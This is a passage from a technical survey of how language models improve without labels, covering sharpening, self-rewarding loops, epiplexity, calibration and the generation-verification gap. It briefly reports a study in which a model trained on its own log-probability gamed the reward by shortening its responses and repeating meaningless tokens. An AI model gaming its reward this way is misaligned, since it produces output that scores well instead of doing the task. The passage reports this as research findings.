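In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of improvement on arithmetic. They trained a small transformer on two million correct additions of numbers with up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first. The model then answered 50,000 problems that were one digit longer, trained on its own answers, and moved on to the next length. It reached nearly perfect accuracy on 100-digit sums without new labels.

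The same loop failed on multiplication because errors accumulated, until Lee and colleagues removed suspect answers by length and by majority vote. The initial correct examples had taught the model how to do the arithmetic, and the later rounds extended the range over which it could do so reliably.

### Epiplexity

Mutual information does not account for the computation needed to use information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) instead measures how well a restricted class of predictors can use the data. By this measure, decrypting a message can "create usable information", and the data-processing inequality no longer holds. *Data Checklist* (2024) states more cautiously that processing creates no new information but can make existing information more usable.

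Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, separate the structure that a limited observer can learn from what looks random to that observer. For data $X$ and a time limit $T$, they consider all programs that can generate such data and compute their probabilities within the limit. The best program is

$$P^*=\arg\min_P\big\{|P|+\mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)]\big\}$$

where $|P|$ is the program's length in bits and the second term is the average number of bits needed to record the data with its help. The two parts of the minimum define

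$$S_T(X)=|P^*|,\qquad H_T(X)=\mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P^*(X)]$$

The first is the epiplexity and the second is the time-bounded entropy. Coin flips have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because no long program predicts them better than a short one. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either. Epiplexity is high when the data contain many patterns that improve prediction enough to justify a longer program.

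Finzi and colleagues prove that a fixed computation can increase time-bounded entropy. A pseudorandom generator turns a random seed of $k$ bits into $n$ bits that no fast program can distinguish from coin flips. The output has only $k$ bits of ordinary entropy, but almost $n$ bits of time-bounded entropy. However, the theorem concerns apparent randomness, and the generator's output has almost no epiplexity.

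An experiment with cellular automata tested how much structure language models can learn from the results of simple rules. Each automaton is a row of 64 cells, each 0 or 1, and a rule updates every cell based on its own value and those of its two neighbors. The models had to predict the row after 48 updates. They learned rule 15 quickly and made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54 they kept improving slowly, and the measured epiplexity, the amount of structure they could learn, was high. All three rules are equally short, so the length of a rule does not limit how much structure a learner can find in its results.

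A model's own outputs can therefore contain patterns it has yet to learn, but those patterns aren't necessarily useful. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity doesn't measure relevance to a particular task. It doesn't measure correctness either, since a multiplication table with the same carrying mistake throughout can have as much structure as a correct one.

### Learnable information gain

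Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, use epiplexity to explain why self-play often stalls. They argue that a model that sets problems, solves them and judges the solutions keeps improving only if the learnable information in its data increases each round.

Researchers estimated epiplexity in the coding tasks of *Absolute Zero* by adding up how much the prediction loss exceeded its final level throughout training. Tasks that required inferring a program from examples had the highest estimates. For a given set of tasks, the estimate first rose and then fell as the learning model got larger, perhaps because larger models memorized the data. When self-play continued for many rounds, the estimate fluctuated instead of rising, the solver got worse and the problems became repetitive.

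These results fit the proposal but don't establish it. Neither experiment includes a run in which learnable information rose steadily, so we cannot tell whether a steady rise would have sustained the improvement. Liu and colleagues call the experiments diagnostic and note that epiplexity has not yet been widely validated.

Wang and colleagues use a different measure, which is easier to track. After each round, they fit a small language model to that round's questions and answers. They then compare how poorly it predicts the next round's data $D_t$ with how poorly it predicts the data $D_{t-1}$ it was fitted to. If the fit is exact, the difference is

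$$C_t=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(D_t\,\|\,D_{t-1})+H(D_t)-H(D_{t-1})$$

In experiments that trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 15 rounds with each of six methods, $C_t$ always fell below a tenth of its initial value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. In the simplest loop, accuracy reached 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15. That loop checked answers against the true ones, so a lack of outside information cannot have caused the decline.

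Accuracy also kept rising for a while after the gain had nearly vanished, which is consistent with the formula. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer otherwise. If training raises the 60% to 90%, the KL term is 0.33 bits, but entropy falls by 0.50 bits, so the information gain $C_t$ is about −0.18 even though the model has become much more accurate. $C_t$ is a useful warning that the data have stopped changing in new ways, but a model can improve without a positive value.

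### What enters from outside

The second premise also needs qualification, because published label-free methods depend on human choices.

The most important outside help is the choice of prompts. Someone selects questions that have definite answers and are neither trivial nor hopeless for the model. TTRL even trained on the questions of the benchmark itself. Lee and colleagues also controlled the order of difficulty and found that their models failed without such a schedule. Systems that write their own questions also need outside help. Liu and colleagues point to one that needed carefully tuned prompts and to others that periodically used true answers to recalibrate the judge.

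A second input is the answer format. To count votes, a program must find the final answer in each response and treat 1/2 and 0.5 as the same number. Wang and colleagues, for example, convert fractions and mathematical notation to a standard form before comparing answers. This supplies information about which differences between responses matter. A reward for correct format supplies more, and Li and colleagues count it as an outside signal by itself. In the RENT experiments, such a reward alone produced part of the gain.

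Researchers may also use a labelled test set to decide when to stop. In the runs by Wang and colleagues, average accuracy was 39.0% without a stopping rule and about 47.2% at the checkpoints that did best on the test. Choosing one of 15 checkpoints provides less than four bits of information, yet it raised accuracy by about eight points. Stopping when $C_t$ stayed low for two rounds required no labels and gave 46.3%.

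These inputs can account for part of a reported gain, but none of them gives the model the answer to a particular question, so the model's own outputs still have to determine which answers to reinforce.

### How many bits an answer key supplies

We can bound the outside information in answer-supervised training. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) points out that $k$ responses to one question yield at most $k\,H(R)$ bits of useful information, where $H(R)$ is the entropy of the reward. For a 0/1 reward, this is at most one bit per response. If three of eight responses are right, the limit is 7.6 bits.

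The actual amount is usually smaller, because responses with the same answer get the same reward. If the eight responses contain three different answers, either one of the three is right or none is. That leaves four possibilities, so the rewards provide at most two bits. R1-Zero's entire training run used about 5.3 million responses, so its answer checks provided at most about 5.3 million bits, or two thirds of a megabyte.

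A model can improve substantially with a very small change to its parameters. Morris and colleagues froze Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained only 13 added parameters, which take up 26 bytes. Training with GRPO and an answer key raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% when all 7.6 billion parameters were trainable. Twenty-six bytes can store only eight random seven-digit phone numbers, which is far too little for a course in mathematics, so most of what the improved model used must already have been in its frozen weights.

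This is strong evidence against the third premise, at least for gains of this size. It does not show that the model could have found the same 26 bytes without an answer key. In practice, even a small number of labels helps. *TraPO* (2025) used 1,000 labelled problems to decide which of the model's own answers to trust on 3,000 unlabelled ones. Its average accuracy was 42.6%, compared with 38.3% for the best label-free method, which used 45,000 problems.

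An answer key also shows which answers are right, which a count of bits does not measure. The earlier model, with a 60% chance of answering each yes-or-no question correctly, provides 0.029 bits per response. A model with a 40% chance provides the same amount, because an answer that is usually wrong is as informative as one that is usually right. Training each model on its own majority answers raises this to a full bit, but makes the first model always right and the second always wrong. The data-processing inequality permits both outcomes. It proves that label-free training cannot supply missing facts, but does not determine whether the answers a model favors are right.

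## Sharpening: training a model towards the responses it already rates highest

The data-processing inequality does not prevent label-free training from raising accuracy, and sharpening is the leading explanation of how this happens. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang and colleagues developed this idea into a theory of the minimum number of samples such training needs and which algorithms come close to it.

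### Self-reward and the sharpened model

The theory begins with a self-reward, a score that depends only on the base model, the prompt and the response. It could be the share of samples that reach the same answer, or a grade that the model gives when prompted to act as a judge. The theorems use the simplest choice, the log-probability of the whole response, including its chain of thought:

$$r_{\text{self}}(y\mid x)=\log\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$$

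Let $y^*(x)$ be the response with the highest probability. A trained model $\hat\pi$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-sharpened if

$$\Pr_x\big[\hat\pi(y^*(x)\mid x)\ge 1-\delta\big]\ge 1-\epsilon$$

With $\epsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.1$, for instance, the model must produce the base model's most likely response at least 90% of the time on at least 95% of prompts, whether or not that response is correct.

### Why the likeliest response is hard to find

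A model can easily score a response by computing the probability of each token in a single pass and multiplying them. Finding the most likely response is much harder, because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. Huang and colleagues proved that this search is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

The proof builds a simple model around max-cut, a puzzle known to be hard. The goal is to divide the points of a network into two teams so that as many links as possible run between the teams. The model assigns each point to a team by a fair coin flip, then writes closing tokens that are more likely to take a certain value when more links run between the teams. Sampling a division and computing its probability are both quick. But finding the most likely response means finding the best division, and 100 points allow about $10^{30}$ assignments.

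This is a form of the generation-verification gap, the difference between how well a model judges responses and how well it produces them. In this theory, judging a response only means computing its probability. Sharpening narrows the gap by searching for high-probability responses during training, so that afterward the model can produce one in a single attempt.

Repeated sampling gets around the hardness if the likeliest response is not too rare. If it has probability $p$, then $\ln(1/\rho)/p$ samples include it with probability at least $1-\rho$. For $p=0.01$, a 95% chance takes 300 samples. The coverage coefficient averages $1/p$ over prompts:

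$$C_{\text{cov}}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

A few hard prompts can dominate this average. If the likeliest response has probability 0.5 on 90% of prompts and one in a million on the rest, the coefficient is about 100,000.

Long chains of thought make it far larger. If the likeliest response has 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, the whole response has probability $0.9^{200}\approx7\times10^{-10}$. Huang and colleagues argue that coverage may be good in practice, because models often produce a correct response within a modest number of attempts. But that evidence concerns the total probability of all correct responses, which can be high even if the single likeliest response is very improbable. More general versions of their theorems ease the requirement by accepting any response whose probability is within a fixed factor of the maximum.

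### How many samples sharpening takes

Suppose an algorithm can draw $N$ responses to each of $n$ prompts and see the probability of each response. Its cost is the total number of responses, $m=nN$. Huang and colleagues proved that for some class $\Pi$ of possible base models, all with coverage coefficients of at most about $C$, every such algorithm needs at least on the order of

$$m\gtrsim\frac{C\,\log|\Pi|}{\epsilon^2\,\big(1+\log(C/\epsilon)\big)}$$

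samples to give the likeliest response more than half the probability on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of prompts. The term $\log|\Pi|$ reflects how many models the algorithm has to tell apart. Halving $\epsilon$ roughly quadruples the cost.

In the proof, one easy prompt comes up most of the time and the others are rare. Each rare prompt has $M$ responses that are almost equally likely, except for one that is twice as likely as the rest. Until that response is sampled, one cannot tell from the samples which of the unseen responses it is. The rare prompts come up with a frequency proportional to $\epsilon$, and $M$ can be as large as about $C/\epsilon$ without raising the average coverage coefficient above $C$. The low frequency and the large $M$ together give the factor $1/\epsilon^2$.

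A simple method almost reaches this limit. It draws $N$ responses per prompt, keeps the one with the highest probability and fine-tunes the model on the results. This is STaR's loop with likelihood in place of the answer key. It succeeds with probability at least $1-\rho$ using

$$m=O\left(\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log(|\Pi|/\rho)\,\log(1/\delta)}{\delta\,\epsilon^2}\right)$$

samples, which matches the lower bound for a fixed $\delta$, apart from logarithmic factors.

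But drawing the same number of responses for every prompt is wasteful. A second version stops after $k$ responses if the best so far has probability at least $\ln(2/\delta)/k$. With $\delta=0.1$, it stops after 8 responses if the best has probability 0.4, but needs 300 if the best has probability 0.01. Adapting the number this way improves the dependence on $\epsilon$ from $1/\epsilon^2$ to $1/\epsilon$. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, which applies to algorithms that fix $N$ in advance.

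These guarantees assume that the model can represent the distribution it is learning. Huang and colleagues give a small example where it cannot. Two possible first tokens have identical features, so the model always gives them equal probability, at most one half each. The most likely response begins with one of these tokens, so no amount of training can make the model produce it more than half the time.

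### What reinforcement learning gains and pays

The reinforcement learning version maximizes the self-reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

The solution multiplies each base probability by $e^{r_{\text{self}}/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Because the self-reward is itself a log-probability, this raises the base probabilities to a power:

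$$\pi^*_\beta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

A smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty and more sharpening. With three possible responses, the formula gives:

| | Exponent | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| $\beta=0.5$ | 3 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| $\beta=0.1$ | 11 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.005 |

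The result depends heavily on the gap between the top two responses. If the base probabilities were 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21, the first response would reach only 0.57 at $\beta=0.1$. The theorem for this method therefore has a margin condition, which requires the most likely response to be at least $1+\gamma$ times as probable as any other. $\gamma$ is 0.14 in the table and 0.026 in the example above. The number of samples needed for the guarantee grows as $1/\gamma^2$. Filtering needs no margin because it keeps the more probable of two responses, however small the difference.

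Unlike filtering, which can find only what the base model happens to write, reinforcement learning can explore. An exploring algorithm gets a bonus for trying responses that would help it predict the scores of others. Such prediction is possible if, for example, the log-probability of a response depends on $d$ known features through a weighted sum. For such models, Huang and colleagues proved that exploration needs a number of samples polynomial in $d$, even where the coverage coefficient is exponential in $d$.

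They call this example stylized. Anyone who knew the weights could sharpen the model directly by rescaling them. The algorithm also has to query the probabilities of responses that the base model did not generate. The theorem shows that sharpening can succeed despite poor coverage, but it does not provide a practical method for language models, where the features of a whole response are not known in advance.

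### Sharpening responses and sharpening tokens

Greedy decoding and low-temperature sampling also favor likely text, but they work one token at a time. Sampling at temperature $\tau<1$ raises each next-token probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proved that this produces a different distribution from raising the probability of each whole response to that power.

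The two can even move in opposite directions, as in an example from *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026). Suppose the first token is $a$ with probability 0.4 and $b$ with probability 0.6. Only one continuation can follow $a$, while ten equally likely ones can follow $b$. The most likely response therefore starts with $a$ and has probability 0.4, while each response starting with $b$ has probability 0.06.

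| | Starts with $a$ | Starts with $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Greedy decoding | 0 | 1 |
| Temperature 1/2 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Whole responses, squared | 0.82 | 0.18 |

If a model gives its most likely response a probability above one half, greedy decoding always produces that response, because each of its tokens must also have a probability above one half. Sharpening a model past this point and then decoding greedily is therefore enough to obtain the response.

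Karan and Du see an advantage in sharpening whole responses rather than individual tokens, because a token can be likely even when every continuation after it is unlikely. They associate such tokens with mistakes in reasoning. Without training the model, they sample approximately from the sharpened distribution by repeatedly revising a response. But *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that existing samplers do not reproduce this distribution accurately with a realistic amount of computation, so a high rate of correct answers from such a sampler is weak evidence about the fully sharpened distribution.

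### Experiments

Huang and colleagues first tested selecting responses by likelihood, without any training. They drew up to 50 responses per question from each of seven models on six tasks in mathematics, logic and science, and selected the one the model gave the highest probability. This beat ordinary sampling in every combination of model and task. It beat greedy decoding in only some combinations, but these included every model and every task. Most of the benefit came from the first 10 or 20 samples.

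In some combinations, accuracy fell as the number of samples grew. One reason was that a weak model's probabilities were a poor guide to correctness. Another, seen with GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, was that selection favored short responses, which left out useful reasoning.

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on the selected responses. Compared with greedy decoding from the original model, Phi3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by 19.2% on MATH, 12.5% on ProntoQA (a test of logical deduction) and 1.8% on GSM8K. Mistral-7B gained 8.9% on MATH, with a large uncertainty of 5.6. These results show that training can build the benefit of repeated sampling into the model. The gains may not be typical, because they chose combinations of model and task where selection had already worked well and reported the best checkpoint from each run.

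The preference for short responses becomes more serious in reinforcement learning. A 20-token response with an average probability of 0.8 per token has a total probability of about 0.01. A 200-token response with an average of 0.95 per token has a total of about 0.00004, although the model is more certain of each token. Chen, Chen and colleagues (*PowerFlow*, 2026) trained a model on the objective above, with log-probability as the reward and a KL penalty, and its responses quickly became much shorter. Averaging the log-probability over tokens helped at first, but the model later raised its score by repeating meaningless tokens.

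Their solution adds a correction for length, which they learn separately for each prompt, and a penalty for answers in the wrong format. With exponents of 4 for base models and 2 for instruction-tuned ones, the average accuracies over six benchmarks were:

| | Before training | Low temperature | PowerFlow | GRPO with an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.9% | 30.8% | 34.3% | 32.8% |
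| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.0% | 35.9% | 42.2% | 42.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.1% | 21.9% | 22.9% | 22.3% |

Label-free sharpening can match training with an answer key, at least in this comparison. But much of the gain has simpler causes. On the smallest Qwen model, the format penalty alone reached 29.9%, which accounts for 9 of the 13.4 points gained. On the Llama model, lowering the temperature gave 4.8 of the 5.8 points.

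*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) is more skeptical, arguing that sharpening works at inference time because limited computation stops the search before it reaches the optimum. When reinforcement learning optimized the same objective more thoroughly, training became unstable, while training with a task reward gave larger and steadier gains. The length collapse in Chen and colleagues' experiment fits this explanation, since a better optimizer does more harm when the most likely response is a bad one.

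### The likeliest response and the commonest answer

Apart from length, the likeliest response can also be a poor choice because an answer's probability may be split among many responses that reach it. Suppose answer A has a single response with probability 0.10, and answer B has sixty responses with probability 0.01 each. Another 300 responses, with probability 0.001 each, all give different answers. The likeliest response gives A, but B is the most common answer, six times as likely as A.

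Raising the probabilities of whole responses to a power gives:

| Exponent | $\beta$ | Answer A | Answer B | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base model) | – | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| 1.25 | 4 | 19% | 63% | 18% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 37% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 94% | 6% | under 0.1% |

If B is correct, mild sharpening helps slightly because it removes the scattered answers. Further sharpening reduces accuracy from 63% to 6%, although the average self-reward rises throughout. If A is correct, the same training raises accuracy from 10% to 94%.

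A majority vote uses a different self-reward, the total probability of all responses that share an answer:

$$r_{\text{vote}}(y\mid x)=\sum_{y':\,\text{same answer as }y}\pi_{\text{base}}(y'\mid x)$$

It gives every response with answer B a score of 0.60 and the response with answer A a score of 0.10, so sharpening with this reward leads to B. Both procedures fit Huang and colleagues' general definition of sharpening, but their guarantees for log-probability apply to the most likely response, which may not contain the answer that wins a vote.

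The voting reward has a practical advantage when a correct solution can be written in many ways, because rewording a sentence or reordering two steps splits the solution's probability among several texts without making the solution less sound. In Huang and colleagues' selection experiments, voting and log-probability divided by length both usually gave larger gains than log-probability alone. But voting requires a way to recognize that two answers are the same, which is easy for a number but difficult for a proof or an essay.

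### Repeated self-rewarding

Huang and colleagues kept the base model as the judge throughout. In self-rewarding training, the model produced by each round judges the responses in the next. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyzed this loop with log-probability as the reward and a KL penalty toward the previous model. If each round reaches its exact optimum, it raises the current probabilities to the power $1+1/\beta$. With $\beta=0.5$, the probability of the most likely of the three responses in the earlier table rises from 0.40 to 0.52, 0.76 and then 0.97 over three rounds.

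Their first theorem concerns a single round. Let $\kappa_0$ be the coverage coefficient of the starting model and $n$ the number of training examples per round. On a suitably hard problem, they state, the share of prompts on which the new model gives its own likeliest response at most half the probability is at least on the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0\,\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

If no token of the most likely response has a probability above 0.9, $\kappa_0$ grows at least as fast as $0.9^{-H}$, where $H$ is the length of the response, so a single round may need a very large number of samples.

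As stated, the bound cannot hold for an algorithm that can return any model, because the algorithm could ignore the data and return a model that always writes "7". That model would put all its probability on its own most likely response. The bound makes sense if the new model must give high probability to the *starting* model's most likely response. It is then roughly the same limit as Huang and colleagues' lower bound, solved for the error instead of the number of samples.

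The main theorem covers $T$ rounds. Let $c$ be the lowest probability that the model gives its likeliest response on any prompt in any round, and let $\gamma$ be the smallest gap in log-probability between the top two responses. Then, apart from logarithmic factors,

$$\Pr_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^*(x)\mid x)\le1-\delta\big]\lesssim\frac{F+I_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt n},\qquad F=c^{-1/2},\qquad I_T=\kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

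where $y_T^*(x)$ is the final model's own likeliest response. The error falls as $1/\sqrt n$, so four times as many examples halve it. The term $I_T$ contains the influence of the starting model, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With $n=10{,}000$ and $c=0.01$, each round divides it by about 3.3. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor start.

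The definition of $c$ weakens this conclusion. Because $c$ is a minimum over all rounds, including the start, $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$. $I_T$ is therefore never larger than $F$, even after one round, so further rounds can at most halve the bound. A starting model with very low confidence makes $c$ small, which permanently raises $F$. The theorem thus assumes away much of the difficulty that the repeated rounds are supposed to overcome. Fu and colleagues extend the result to models with a fixed set of features but leave transformers to future work.

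### Consistency and correctness

Even a perfect guarantee of this kind would only show that the model's responses match its own ratings. A model that always writes "7" satisfies the main theorem's conclusion, since it gives the response it rates highest a probability of 1. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference", but the later stages of the theorem don't refer to correct answers either.

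In the exact version of the loop, each round raises the response probabilities to a power. This keeps their order, so the response that is most likely at the start stays the most likely after any number of rounds, and the model becomes more certain of it. If that response is wrong on 30% of prompts, accuracy converges to 70%. Real training can change the order because it uses finite samples and the prompts share parameters, but neither is a reason to expect the changes to favor correct responses.

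A simple formula shows what is missing. Let $\alpha=1+1/\beta$ be the exponent, $\pi_\alpha$ the sharpened distribution for one prompt, and $r$ a task reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Then

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[r]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\alpha}\big(r,\log\pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

A little more sharpening raises accuracy exactly when correct responses have a higher average log-probability than wrong ones. Both averages are weighted by the model's current probabilities, so the difference between them can change sign during training. In the example with sixty responses for answer B, if B is correct, the difference is positive at first because B's responses are more likely than the scattered ones. It becomes negative once A's responses hold most of the probability that remains on wrong answers.

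Huang and colleagues say their framework makes a "tacit assumption" that the likeliest response is useful. In support, they report that correct responses tended to have higher log-probabilities than wrong ones in the combinations of model and task they examined. But this comparison pools responses to different questions. Responses to easy questions tend to be both likely and correct, so the pattern could appear even if likelihood did not distinguish right from wrong responses to any single question. The selection experiments are better evidence because they compare responses to the same question, and in them selecting responses by likelihood did better than ordinary sampling.

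He et al. conclude that, for label-free rewards in general, sharpening amplifies correct answers where the model's confidence matches correctness and reinforces errors where it does not. The sharpening theorems assume this match, so we need a separate argument for why pretraining would produce it.

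## Why a model's confidence might track the truth

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and much of that text contains correct answers, so the answers a model favors are plausibly right more often than the others. Two accounts go further. According to one, pretraining makes a model's confidence match its accuracy. According to the other, a model can often judge an answer better than it can produce one.

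### Semantic calibration

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days with a forecast 70% chance of rain. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, apply this idea to a language model's answers instead of its exact wordings, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. As in the voting reward, the probability $q_x(a)$ of answer $a$ to question $x$ is the total over all responses that give it. The model's favorite answer and its confidence are

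$$a^*=\arg\max_a q_x(a),\qquad c=q_x(a^*)$$

The model is semantically calibrated if, among all questions with confidence $c$, the favorite answer is right in a share $c$ of cases.

Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a miscalibrated base model could easily reduce its training loss. Suppose a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 0.7 on each of a set of questions, but that answer is right on only 60% of them. The model could scale down the probabilities of all responses with that answer until they total 0.6, and scale up the rest to total 0.4. The log-probability of the correct text would fall by $\ln(0.7/0.6)\approx0.154$ on 60% of the questions and rise by $\ln(0.4/0.3)\approx0.288$ on the others. The average loss would drop by about 0.023 per question, even though the model had learned no new facts.

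In general, multiply the probability of every response with the favorite answer by $e^\tau$ and rescale. If the favorite answer is right in a share $A$ of cases, the loss changes by

$$\Delta L(\tau)=\log\big(1-c+c\,e^{\tau}\big)-A\,\tau$$

The slope at $\tau=0$ is $c-A$ and the curve is convex, so making no adjustment is best exactly when $A=c$. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind, chosen according to its confidence, can lower its loss.

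Pretraining will find the adjustment only if it is easy to learn. Because the model writes one token at a time, it has to spread the adjustment over many tokens. It does this by multiplying each token's probability by a factor proportional to $1-g+g\,e^\tau$, where $g$ is the chance that a response continuing with that token will end in the favorite answer. A second theorem shows that a model with access to $g$ needs only a small extra computation to make the adjustment. The model has to predict its own answer, which does not require access to the correct one.

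The rest of the argument is a conjecture. It assumes that pretraining makes all the improvements that are easy to learn, and that this holds for each type of question separately. The questions must also resemble the pretraining data. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. The loss measures how well the model predicts what people have written, so its confidence can track the truth only where that text is accurate.

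### Where calibration holds and where it fails

Researchers ran over 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. For each question, they sampled 50 responses and counted how often each answer appeared. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly all well calibrated, including models with under a billion parameters. More accurate models were no better calibrated.

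Instruction-tuned models were often overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example responses were better calibrated than a version that also learned from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. This fits the theory, because only training on the log-probability of reference text penalizes miscalibration. A reward for correct answers favors putting all the probability on the answer most likely to be right.

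Chain of thought also made base models miscalibrated on mathematics, although the same models were calibrated when they answered immediately. This is presumably because a model can't predict an answer it hasn't worked out yet. To test this explanation, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-on networks to predict a Qwen2.5 model's distribution of final answers from the question alone. The better these predictions were, the better calibrated the model was.

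Most label-free methods for reasoning use chains of thought, so the argument gives no guarantee where we need one most. But a model's confidence can err in a helpful direction. On GSM8K, base models that reasoned first were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, even when it had only a small lead. Instruction-tuned models were also underconfident there, but they were overconfident on the harder mathematics set. The same training method could therefore start from a favorable position on easy problems but not on hard ones.

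### A gain and its ceiling

On questions where a calibrated model has confidence 0.7, its most probable answer is right 70% of the time. A single sample is right with probability 0.7 when that answer is right, and with at most the remaining probability of 0.3 when it is wrong. Overall, a single sample is right at most $0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.3=58\%$ of the time. A fully sharpened model always gives the original model's most probable answer, so it is right 70% of the time. Sharpening therefore raises accuracy by at least 12 points, without answers from any outside source.

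| Starting confidence | Accuracy of one sample | Accuracy after full sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9–30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 25–50% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 49–58% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 81–82% | 90% |

The lower figure in each range applies when the model never produces the right answer on questions where its favorite is wrong.

Calibration also sets a ceiling on accuracy. After full sharpening, the model's confidence is 1 on every question, but it is still right on only 70% of them, so training has removed the calibration it relied on. All samples for a question agree, so a vote gives every response the same reward, and confidence no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. When the starting model's confidence varies across questions, the ceiling is its average confidence, which one could measure without labels if the model were known to be calibrated.

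An underconfident model can gain more. If its favorite answer has probability 0.5 but is right 95% of the time, sharpening raises accuracy from at most 50% to 95%. An overconfident model gains less and may lose accuracy. If its favorite answer has probability 0.7 but is right only 40% of the time, a single sample is right at most $0.4\times0.7+0.6\times0.3=46\%$ of the time, and the sharpened model is right 40% of the time.

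Label-free training needs a model's confidence to match correctness, and calibration gives a reason to expect some of that match. But calibration holds on average, so the majority answer to an individual question can still be wrong. Calibration also concerns answers rather than whole responses, so it supports voting more directly than it supports the log-probability reward of the sharpening theorems.

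### The generation-verification gap

A model can also read a response and judge whether it is correct. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much such judgments help. Let $J(f)$ be the accuracy of a model $f$, and let a model $g$ give each response a score $\hat u_g(x,y)$. A weight function $w$ turns scores into weights, for example 1 for accepted responses and 0 for rejected ones. The generation-verification gap is the gain in accuracy from reweighting:

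$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g)=J(f_w)-J(f),\qquad f_w(y\mid x)\propto f(y\mid x)\,w\big(\hat u_g(x,y)\big)$$

In self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. A relative version divides the gain on each question by the room for improvement, so an accurate model isn't penalized for having few errors left.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, and the judge accepts right responses at rate $u$ and wrong ones at rate $v$. Then

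$$\mathrm{gap}=\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(u-v)}{p\,u+(1-p)\,v}$$

With $p=0.6$, $u=0.9$ and $v=0.4$, accuracy among accepted responses is 77%, a gap of 17 points. The gap is positive whenever the judge accepts right responses more often than wrong ones. A calibrated vote is the special case in which the judge accepts only the most common answer, so the 12 points gained at confidence 0.7 are also a generation-verification gap.

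Song and colleagues sampled 128 responses per question from base models and had a model judge each one. On GSM8K and MATH, the smallest models had no positive gap under nearly every judging method. When the judge reasoned before giving a score, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used in pretraining.

The type of task mattered too. On factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, Qwen2-72B was right 41% of the time, but its gap was below one point, perhaps because recognizing the right fact requires having learned it. On small sudoku puzzles, the same model was right 9% of the time and had a gap of 17 points, while smaller Qwen2 models had essentially no gap. A computer program can easily check a sudoku, but a language model has to learn how.

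### Why improvement slows

When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen1.5 models on their own accepted responses, the gap nearly vanished within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe this slowdown with two equations. $U_s$ is the average negative log-probability of a response the model samples. $U_v$ is the same quantity for a response it selects from several samples, first discarding those it scores poorly and then taking the one with the highest average log-probability per token. Lower values count as greater capability. With $G=U_s-U_v$, the equations are

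$$\frac{dU_s}{dt}=-\alpha k\,(G-G_\infty),\qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt}=-\beta k\,(G-G_\infty)$$

where $\alpha>\beta$ and $G_\infty$ is the gap at which training stalls. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$G(t)=G_\infty+(G_0-G_\infty)\,e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)t},\qquad U_s(\infty)=U_s(0)-\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-\beta}\,(G_0-G_\infty)$$

Progress slows because its speed is proportional to the part of the gap that can still close. If the first half of the total improvement takes three epochs, the next quarter takes three more, and the next eighth takes another three.

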